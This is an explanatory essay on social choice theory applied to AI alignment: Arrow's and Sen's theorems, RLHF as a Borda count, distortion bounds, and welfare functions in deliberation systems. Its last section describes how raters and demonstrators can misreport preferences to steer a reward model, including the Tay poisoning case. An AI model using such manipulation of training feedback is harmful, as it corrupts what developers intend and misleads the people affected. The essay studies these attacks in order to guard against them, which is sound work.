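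His case rests on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six troubling conclusions. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Under a concave sum, fewer people with barely good lives can outweigh a small, well-off population than under a plain sum. Suppose 0 is the utility of a life that is neither good nor bad. If we add the square roots of utilities, 100 people at a utility of 100 have a total of 1,000, and any group of more than 10,000 people at 0.01 has a higher total. Under the plain sum, that group would need more than a million people.

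The theorem matters only when an AI's choices affect who will exist. Hibbard avoids part of the problem by counting only the people alive when the AI makes a decision, so the AI has no reason to create people who are easy to please. That wouldn't help an AI whose task was to compare policies for future generations.

Eckersley also considers letting an AI learn its objective from human feedback. He argues that the conflict would remain if the learned objective ranked every outcome, because people's judgements contain the conflicting principles. He prefers an AI that is sometimes unsure which outcome is better, and he proves how unsure it must be.

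Suppose n principles form a circle, like the friends' majority preferences. The AI must leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided, because if it leaves only one, the others together imply an answer to it. The AI could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/n or more. With three principles, at least one has no more than a two-thirds chance of being satisfied.

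An AI still has to act when it is unsure. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option or choose at random, though he considers none of these ideal. Developers could adopt his proposal and still use welfare sums. They could have an AI prefer one outcome to another only if its welfare sum is higher under every plausible curvature, and consult people otherwise.

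### Mishra's case for narrow alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the ones people prefer. Mishra concludes that no single voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms, and that developers should disclose the rule they use.

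One of his examples has three outputs. Among the people judging them, 30% rank them 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If the output with the most first places wins, that is output 2. If output 3 drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, output 1 beats output 2 by 55% to 45%. Majority votes between pairs form a cycle, in which output 1 beats output 2, output 2 beats output 3, and output 3 beats output 1.

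Arrow's theorem is a good reason to disclose the voting rule. It does not show that democratic training is impossible, because many rules treat every voter equally and violate a condition other than non-dictatorship. The theorem also does not apply to training that uses ratings that can be compared across people instead of rankings.

Mishra's stronger conclusion, that universal alignment by this method is impossible, comes from a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that a rule can't both respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide a matter private to them, if people may have any preferences at all. Mishra's illustration, about statements on a political party, doesn't produce the conflict, since the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies all his conditions.

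*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives Sen's original example, in which two people, Prude and Lewd, disagree about who should read a controversial book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides whether he himself reads it, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular.

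A welfare sum breaks the circle by overriding somebody's private choice whenever doing so makes the total larger. Comparable utilities don't remove this conflict, so Sen's theorem is a more lasting problem for a welfare-maximizing AI than Arrow's. The conflict arises because each person cares about what the other reads. An AI that gives different users different answers can often let each of them decide private matters, but only if it ignores their preferences about other people's choices.

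Mishra recommends building models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everybody. This helps if the members of each group agree, but Arrow's theorem also applies to a group of two. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues also point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that separate AIs with different goals may come into conflict.

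### Methods that remain usable

Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about the same theorems. They propose that developers choose an aggregation rule openly, using what social choice theorists have learned since Arrow about weakening his conditions.

One response to Arrow's theorem is to stop requiring that a method handle every possible set of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, preferences like these never produce a majority cycle. In this case, warm porridge wins. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) finds that a cyclic structure is necessary as well as sufficient for its strongest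 Arrow-style impossibility. People's views on a single question, such as how cautious an AI should be, might fit the bears' pattern, but their views on whole answers probably won't, because answers vary in accuracy, tone and politics all at once.

Conitzer and colleagues say that a method that uses only rankings generally has to weaken independence to avoid giving a few people too much power. The Borda count does this by giving each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that a common way of training language models approximates the Borda count. *Aggregation* describes a weaker form of independence that the Borda count satisfies. This condition lets the choice between two options depend on how many others each person ranks between them, which is a rough sign of how strongly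 that person prefers one to the other.

If a developer weakens Arrow's independence condition, several defensible voting rules remain, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

People can also supply more information. If they grade options from "excellent" to "terrible", a method that ranks options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If people have very different standards for "good", a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) makes the general point that Arrow's result depends heavily on often unstated assumptions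 about information.

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) add that impossibility theorems typically concern the worst case, while developers care about the preferences people actually have. They describe work that uses conditions like Arrow's to design and audit AI systems that learn from data. They also warn that a system trained to meet such a condition approximately may violate it without anyone noticing.

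In one of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals, a model would predict how each member of a representative population would rate a response, and a welfare function would combine the predicted ratings into a single score for training. That function could naturally be a concave sum. However accurate the predictions were, developers would still have to choose a common scale for comparing one person's 7 out of 10 with another's.

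## What do language models trained on many people's preferences maximize?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts from comparisons between answers rather than ratings on a common scale, which developers of language models rarely have. It turns these comparisons into a single score for the model to maximize. The score serves as a welfare function, but it is neither a plain sum nor a concave sum of people's utilities.

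### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, people called annotators compare pairs of answers to many prompts. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to z depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

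Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. In practice, it minimizes a loss that adds up the following term for every comparison:

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's score is 2 lower.

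Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(βr)

where a higher β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher. The model will produce the better-scoring answer 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on what the model does. (Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model, but has the same ideal result.)

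The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score and that annotators disagree because they perceive it imperfectly. This assumption is reasonable if annotators are checking arithmetic. If they disagree because they have different values, fitting the scores combines their preferences as an election would, and the loss function determines the voting rule.

### Training as a Borda count

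The voting rule is clearest when the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. The loss is then lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The actual average is the answer's Borda score, or how often it beats an answer drawn at random from those the annotators compare. Since raising an answer's reward r(y) raises all of its predicted win rates, answers with higher Borda scores must have higher rewards.

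Suppose five people compare three answers equally often. Three people rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **1.55** |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted rewards imply that Y beats X 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. This error arises because a high reward for Y improves the fit to the comparisons between Y and Z, in which everyone prefers Y. If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained model will produce Y about 20 times as often as X.

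Now suppose the three people value X at 1 and Y at 0.1, while the other two value Y at 1 and X at 0. The plain sum is higher for X, 3 to 2.3. The sum of square roots is also higher for X, 3.00 to 2.95, but the sum of logarithms is higher for Y because two people value X at 0.

Y's higher reward does not show that training gave extra weight to the two people who do badly under X. Suppose those two instead valued X at 0.9, Z at 0.95 and Y at 1. Everyone would then get at least 0.9 from X, while three people would get only 0.1 from Y, so the plain sum, every concave sum and maximin would all favour X. Y would still have the higher reward, because the rankings would be the same as before.

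According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics say this can reward bland answers.

The result also depends on which answers the annotators see. Y leads only because it does well against Z. If Z made up less than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons, X would have the higher reward, and adding three paraphrases of X would be enough. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-duplicates. In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share their weight, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

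A routine step in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Many developers record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, X wins both of its contests, so it would have the highest reward.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the answers rather than scoring each answer independently. As a result, it can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results.

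The proof uses two features, which we can call detail and warmth, measured relative to answer C. Two annotators value both features equally. A third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Utility for each of the two | Utility for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

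Two of the annotators rank the first three answers A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, B, A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model puts B's reward exactly halfway between the other two. This fit requires weights of about 0.47 for detail and 0 for warmth. Adding a near-copy of each answer to the data barely changes the weights. One copy, C′, is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than C. All three annotators prefer C′ to C, but the reward is about −0.005 for C′ and 0 for C.

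The fit has only two weights, and the large disagreements over A, B and C determine both. Putting C and C′ in the right order would barely reduce the loss. Ge and colleagues show that the same problem affects a wide class of convex losses, not just the Bradley–Terry loss. These losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if some achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, training produces it.

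They propose a rule, "Leximax Copeland subject to PO", that meets both conditions. But it builds a ranking directly instead of minimizing a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into existing training. As a compromise, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning a linear reward. On both synthetic and real data, this reward violates the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

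Training can reverse a unanimous preference even with a more flexible reward model, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there are datasets with only three annotators and two features on which this happens. The same is true of neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each dataset is built to defeat a particular size of model, so a larger model could still handle it.

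Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison points in a direction in feature space, such as towards more warmth and less detail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. The proof also requires at least two annotators with different preferences and a convex loss that meets some mild conditions.

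This is because, with such even data, turning the reward's weights towards an annotator's preferences always reduces that annotator's share of the loss. If the reward violated a unanimous preference, some small turn would bring it closer to every annotator's preferences at once, so it couldn't have been the best fit. Covering all directions is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly might require reweighting comparisons or collecting more of them.

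This remedy doesn't restore pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of annotators want one direction and 49% want another, the condition requires the reward to follow the 51% completely. A small change in opinion would then reverse the reward. A compromise between the two might be better.

They also suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Some developers already ask for comparisons based on such principles. Unanimity matters more in this setting because it will be much more common among a handful of principles than among thousands of people. If a unanimous preference were reversed, an answer that was both less helpful and more harmful could get a higher reward.

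### Finer distinctions and more cycles

Richer features also have a drawback, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The paper splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish between answers that people judge differently. The other comes from majority cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

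In the smallest example, the first of three answers beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. A reward model that can't tell the first and third apart has to predict a tie between them. A model that can tell all three apart still can't score each answer above the next all the way around this cycle. The best either model can do is give all three the same reward, so finer features only change the source of the error from failing to distinguish the answers to being unable to represent a cycle with single scores.

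More detailed features reduced the first kind of error and increased the second on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This is weaker evidence against detailed features than it seems. If more detailed features only add distinctions, a reward model can give the added distinctions no weight and reproduce any scores it could have given before. Total error would therefore never rise with added detail if the reward were unrestricted and the fit perfect, so the increase must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting. Even so, better features can't remove a cycle in people's preferences.

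### What comparisons don't reveal

Could a better method recover the plain sum from the same comparisons? If people's choices are perfectly consistent, a comparison shows only which answer they prefer, not by how much. Some inconsistency helps, because people choose less predictably when they care less. Let each person's chance of choosing y over z be

1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

where u is that person's own utility, between 0 and 1, and a higher η means more consistent choices. At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, the figure is 62%.

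If a developer could ask one person the same questions many times, they could use these frequencies to infer the gaps between that person's utilities. With one choice from each of many people, the developer sees only the average frequency, and very different populations can produce the same average. Suppose one person in five values a technical answer at 1 and a simple one at 0, and the other four value the simple answer at 0.1 and the technical one at 0. Each answer is chosen about half the time, as it would be if everyone were indifferent, but the technical answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the simple one has 0.08.

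This problem arises because the curve that turns utility into choices flattens as the gap in utility grows, so one strong preference moves the average less than several weak ones with the same total strength. Halpern and colleagues note that, unless the curve is a straight line, comparisons can't reliably identify the answer with the higher plain sum of utilities, even between two answers.

The assumption that η is the same for everyone also matters a lot, because it implies that two people who choose equally consistently care equally strongly, which is an interpersonal comparison. Someone who chooses carelessly would seem to have weak preferences, however much was at stake for them.

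### How much welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half the achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. Because distortion is based on average utility, it gives no extra weight to the worse-off.

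Suppose there are hundreds of simple answers and one technical answer, with the same utilities as before. Every answer beats every other about half the time. No method can find the technical answer from one comparison per person, and picking at random will almost always produce a simple one, with about 0.4 times the utility. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

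η / (4c), where c = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) − ½

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game and is unrelated to Nash welfare. Two copies of a model compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and the model is trained toward a strategy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. If one answer beats every other by a majority, as X does in the five-person example, the model always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, it chooses randomly among several answers.

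The proof is short. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the choice curve flattens out, each person's choices satisfy

P(y beats z) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × u(y) − c × u(z)

Let y come from the Nash-trained model and z from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash-trained model wins at least half the time, so the left side, averaged over people and answers, can't be negative. This means η/4 times the Nash-trained model's average utility is at least c times the highest average utility, which gives the limit above.

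Standard training has a higher worst-case distortion. With no penalty for departing from the original model, it picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the limit and grows at least in proportion to η when η is large.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
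|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent choices make the guarantees worse, because they hide the difference between strong and weak preferences.

The gap between the two methods can be much larger when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Suppose 97.5% of people value answer R at 1, P at 0.2 and Q at 0, and the other 2.5% value Q at 1 and the rest at 0. With η = 5, P beats R 3.0% of the time and Q beats R 3.1% of the time. If R appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as P or Q, the rewards for P and Q depend almost entirely on how often each beats R, so Q gets a slightly higher reward than P.

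This does no harm if the model can produce R, which has the highest reward. But suppose the original model almost never produces R and splits its answers between P and Q. If training can't move the model far enough to reach R, it may put nearly all the probability on Q, even though Q's average utility is 0.025 and P's is 0.195. In the worst cases of this kind, standard training's distortion grows exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps the guarantee in the table, provided we compare it with models that stay equally close to the original.

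These cases depend on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad standard training can be without this mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, revisits the question by analyzing training with clipped rewards, and its subtitle calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is best read as a warning about reusing comparison data from a very different model.

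A model can also do better by giving different people different answers. If half of users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite preference, no single policy can achieve an average above 0.5, but a model that knows which group a user belongs to can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash approach to groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, and each person makes only one comparison. Every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, and groups whose members share a favourite answer can do much better.

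They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method protects groups that the developer names, but not a badly served person within one of them. It also can't help when the same answer must apply to everyone, as with a public policy.

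### Two comparisons per person

Favouring the worse-off requires still more information. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The plain sum is the same for both, but any strictly concave sum is higher for the equal answer. If each person compares the two answers once, each answer wins half the time. The same would be true if the two answers swapped places, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one is equal.

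Halpern and colleagues report proofs from 2026 that one comparison per person is not enough to optimize a more egalitarian objective, even if everyone's utility is a linear function of an answer's features. Under mild conditions on the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how those preferences are distributed across the population. The developer can then optimize any welfare function they choose.

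A second comparison, linked to the same person's first, can separate indifference from conflict even when the totals are the same. Suppose each of two answers receives half of all choices. If everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, people who face the same pair again will repeat their choice half the time. If the population is divided between strong supporters of each answer, nearly everyone will repeat their choice.

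Asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can provide similar information. Even with this information, a common scale is still necessary, and a concave sum also needs a zero point for each person, which choices don't reveal.

### Training with an explicit welfare function

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system with an explicit welfare function. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a group of people could agree on. Participants wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated candidate statements.

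The reward model then learned to predict, from each person's written opinion, how much they would agree with a statement. A welfare function combined the group's predicted scores, and the system chose the candidate statement with the highest combined score. The researchers considered welfare functions ranging from the plain average to maximin.

The choice of welfare function matters when a statement divides the group. Suppose the system predicts that three people will rate one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. The average selects the first statement, while the product and maximin select the second. Standard training has no comparable setting, because it merges everyone's choices into one reward before any welfare function could apply.

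People preferred the system's statements to those from a model that relied on prompting alone more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by participants more than 65% of the time. The system also did better than a similar model without the final ranking step, which suggests that choosing by predicted welfare helped. We can't infer from that comparison how much curvature people would want. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out while generating a statement, those members were more likely to disagree with it, so the statements depended on whose opinions were included.

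This system's successor, the Habermas Machine, dropped the welfare function. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). The machine's reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. If one statement beats every other by a majority, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strength of chains of majority victories. The participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system writes a revised version.

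Rankings need no common scale, but they don't show how strongly people object. If the predicted ratings in the example were 6, 6 and 1 for the first statement, the second would win even on the plain sum, by 15 to 13. The Schulze method would still choose the first, because two of the three people prefer it.

The revision step may make up for some of this, since a person who strongly objects can say why. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups often moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers analyzed the text and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. They found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

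Some later systems don't settle on one statement or one reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that learns a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the divisions in the population. The developer can use the set to show users several answers, let users pick the model closest to their own views, or sample from the models so that minority preferences shape some answers.

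## How do stakeholders gain by misreporting what they want?

All of these methods rely on honest answers. But someone who knows how an AI will use an answer can often get a better outcome by giving a false one. An and Du treat annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic. Making the welfare function more concave changes which lies benefit the person telling them, but usually some still do.

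### Overstating and understating

Return to the 100 units of computing time. A honestly reports a utility of 2√x from x units. B's true utility from y units is √y, but B can claim k√y for some other number k. If the AI maximizes the sum of u^ρ/ρ, it chooses the split at which

y/x = (k/2)^(2ρ/(2 − ρ))

B gets more time by claiming a larger k when ρ is positive and a smaller k when ρ is negative.

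| Rule | B's units if honest | B claims 4√y | B claims ½√y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (ρ = 1) | 20 | **80** | 6 |
| Sum of square roots (ρ = ½) | 39 | **61** | 28 |
| Sum of logarithms (ρ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of −1/utility (ρ = −1) | 61 | 39 | **72** |
| Maximin | 80 | 20 | **94** |

Under the plain sum, B pretends to make excellent use of the time, while under maximin B pretends to be badly off. The lie under maximin lowers A's true utility from 8.9 to 4.9 and raises B's to 9.7. A, who reports honestly, ends up much worse off than B, even though maximin is based only on the worst-off person's utility.

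Rules closer to the logarithm reduce the gain from these lies. By claiming 4√y, B gains 60 units under the plain sum but only 23 under the sum of square roots.

If A can lie too, the choice of curvature may stop mattering. Suppose A and B can each claim any multiple of √x between the same fixed minimum and maximum. Under the plain sum both claim the maximum, and under maximin both claim the minimum. Either way, their reports match, so each gets 50 units. A developer who wanted the largest total welfare gets 21.2 instead of the 22.4 that honest reports would give, and one who wanted to help the worst-off person leaves B with 7.1 instead of 8.9.

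### Hiding diminishing returns

With the sum of logarithms, B gains nothing by multiplying its reported utility by a constant, but it can gain by misreporting the shape of its utility function. Suppose B reports a utility of y instead of √y, claiming that the hundredth unit of time is as useful as the first. Extra time now adds 1/(2x) per unit to the total if A gets it and 1/y if B does. The total is highest when these are equal, at y = 2x, so B's share rises from 50 units to about 67.

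If A and B would both get nothing without an agreement, this rule is the same as Nash bargaining. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied such lies in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, summarizes their result that when two people divide a single good and may report only concave utilities, each does best by reporting a linear one, whatever the other reports.

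The bargain settles where a little more time would raise both people's reported utilities by the same percentage. If B's reported utility is concave and starts at zero, a little more time raises it by at most the same percentage as it raises B's time. A linear report reaches that maximum at every share, so no other such report gets B more time.

When both people report linear utilities, they divide the time equally, so a risk-averse person can gain by falsely reporting a linear utility. Suppose A's utility is the square root of the time A receives, and B's is linear. Honest reports give A 33 units and B 67, but A gets 50 by reporting a linear utility. B can't gain this way, because B's true utility is already the least concave one the rules permit.

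Gómez also considers reports without that restriction. If the reports make the set of possible utilities non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. In the computing-time example, B could then claim increasing returns and get 75 units if A reports honestly. Any split between 25/75 and 75/25 can be an equilibrium, meaning neither person would gain by changing only their own report. Whoever can commit to a report first has the advantage.

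With several goods, such as computing time and storage, people can also lie about which good they prefer. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), no single lie is then best against every report the other person could make. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, one equilibrium of this game is the division a market would produce if both people started with equal budgets and traded according to their true utilities. So two liars can still end up with a reasonable division, but Kıbrıs warns that manipulated bargains may also be inefficient.

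### Ratings from 0 to 1

Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 limits exaggeration, but people can still lie about the options between their worst and their best.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Honest total | 1.0 | **2.4** | 1.8 |
| Total if B rates Y at 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | **1.8** |

If B rates Y at 0, the AI picks Z, which is worth 1 to B, instead of Y, which is worth 0.7. The true total falls from 2.4 to 1.8. The same lie works if the AI adds the square roots of the ratings, because it lowers Y's total from 2.67 to 1.84, below Z's 1.89.

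It doesn't work under the product or maximin, because A's rating of 0 for Z counts as a veto. But B can use a veto too. Suppose A, B and C rate Y at 1, 0.7 and 1, rate Z at 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and all rate X at 0. If everyone reports honestly, Y wins under both rules. If B reports 0 for Y instead, B's favorite, Z, wins.

The square root has a further weakness when people can choose their ratings freely. Someone who wants to add 0.7 to an option's total can report 0.49. People who understand the rule and report strategically can therefore have the same influence on a sum of square roots as on a plain sum of ratings, so the two rules are strategically equivalent for them.

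In a large group, a strategic person usually does best by rating each option either 0 or 1. One person's rating matters only when two options are almost tied, and the chance that it changes the result is roughly proportional to how far the person moves it. If raising an option's rating by 0.1 helps, raising it by 0.5 helps about five times as much.

In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier study voting rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is not equivalent to abstaining and no mixture of other ballots can reproduce it. In large elections, two rules with the same extremal ballots (apart from a change of scale) are strategically equivalent. So a rule that lets people rate each option anywhere from 0 to 1 works like approval voting, in which people approve or reject each option.

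If misreporting pushes every rating to 0 or 1, each option's total depends only on how many people approve of it, so a concave welfare sum, such as the sum of square roots, always agrees with the plain sum. The ratings no longer distinguish people who would be slightly disappointed from those who would be miserable.

The result doesn't hold for small groups. *Overstating*, an earlier paper by Núñez and Laslier, finds that voters in small electorates don't need to exaggerate fully. In the example with A, B and C, any rating below 0.1 for Y makes Z win. But *Overstating* also finds that offering more grades in such elections doesn't much change which options can win.

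### Raters who steer a reward model

The people who compare answers for a language model can also lie. In the earlier example of standard training, three people ranked the answers X, Y, Z and two ranked them Y, Z, X, which gave Y the highest reward. Suppose the two actually prefer X to Z. If they had said so, X would have received the highest reward, winning 80% of its comparisons to Y's 70%. By ranking X last, they lower its win rate to 60%, so Y, their favorite, gets the highest reward instead. The developer can't distinguish this lie from a sincere dislike of X from the comparisons alone.

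Using an explicit welfare function doesn't prevent such lies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes methods that estimate separate rewards for different raters and then combine them. In one example, answers have two features, which we can call brevity and humour. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on each, and answer *b* scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about humour. The plain sum of their rewards is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the AI should choose *a*.

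The first rater then pretends to dislike humour as much as they like brevity. Their reported utility from *a* falls from 0.5 to 0, which reduces *a*'s total to 0.5, so *b* wins. The lie raises the first rater's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Adding the square roots of the utilities instead gives the same result.

The same false report works under maximin if the second rater values brevity and humour at half strength each. Honest reports give a minimum of 0.5 for *a* and 0.375 for *b*. The false report reduces the minimum for *a* to 0.

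In the worst case, one liar can destroy almost all the value of the result. Suppose 100 honest raters each care about accuracy, but at only a hundredth of the maximum strength the method allows. One more rater doesn't care about accuracy and very slightly prefers an inaccurate answer that happens to be full of exclamation marks. Nobody cares about exclamation marks, but if this rater claims to love them at maximum strength, that one report can narrowly outweigh the other 100, and the AI picks an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone.

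A rater can make such a claim without stating a number, because perfectly consistent choices look like strong preferences. Scaling each rater's utilities from 0 to 1 would prevent this worst case, because the accurate answer would win by 100 to 1, but it wouldn't prevent lies like B's about option Y.

### Lying by example

People can mislead even an AI that learns by watching them, because they can change how they behave when they know it is watching. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns from several demonstrators and tries to maximize the plain sum of their utilities. The AI uses a standard technique to match the features of its own behaviour to their average across the demonstrations.

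Suppose two people, A and B, show a robot how to divide ten hours between cooking and cleaning, and the robot follows the average of their demonstrations. A cooks for two hours. B wants the robot to cook for six, but demonstrating six hours honestly would make the average four. B can raise the average to six by cooking for all ten hours. With N people, the best lie is to demonstrate N times what you want minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations, or as close to that as the task allows.

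Fickinger and colleagues prove that a demonstrator can compute the most profitable lie in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In a small simulated grid world, their program found it very quickly. Some researchers had hoped that finding a profitable lie would be too hard to compute.

A real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They did this partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending many of them.

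The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the demonstrator. For example, B would have to eat whatever B cooked during the demonstration. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct results of their own demonstration, relative to a weight of 1 for what the AI does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. In the case of a single choice, this is because a person who demonstrates dishonestly loses at least β and can't gain more than M from the AI's response.

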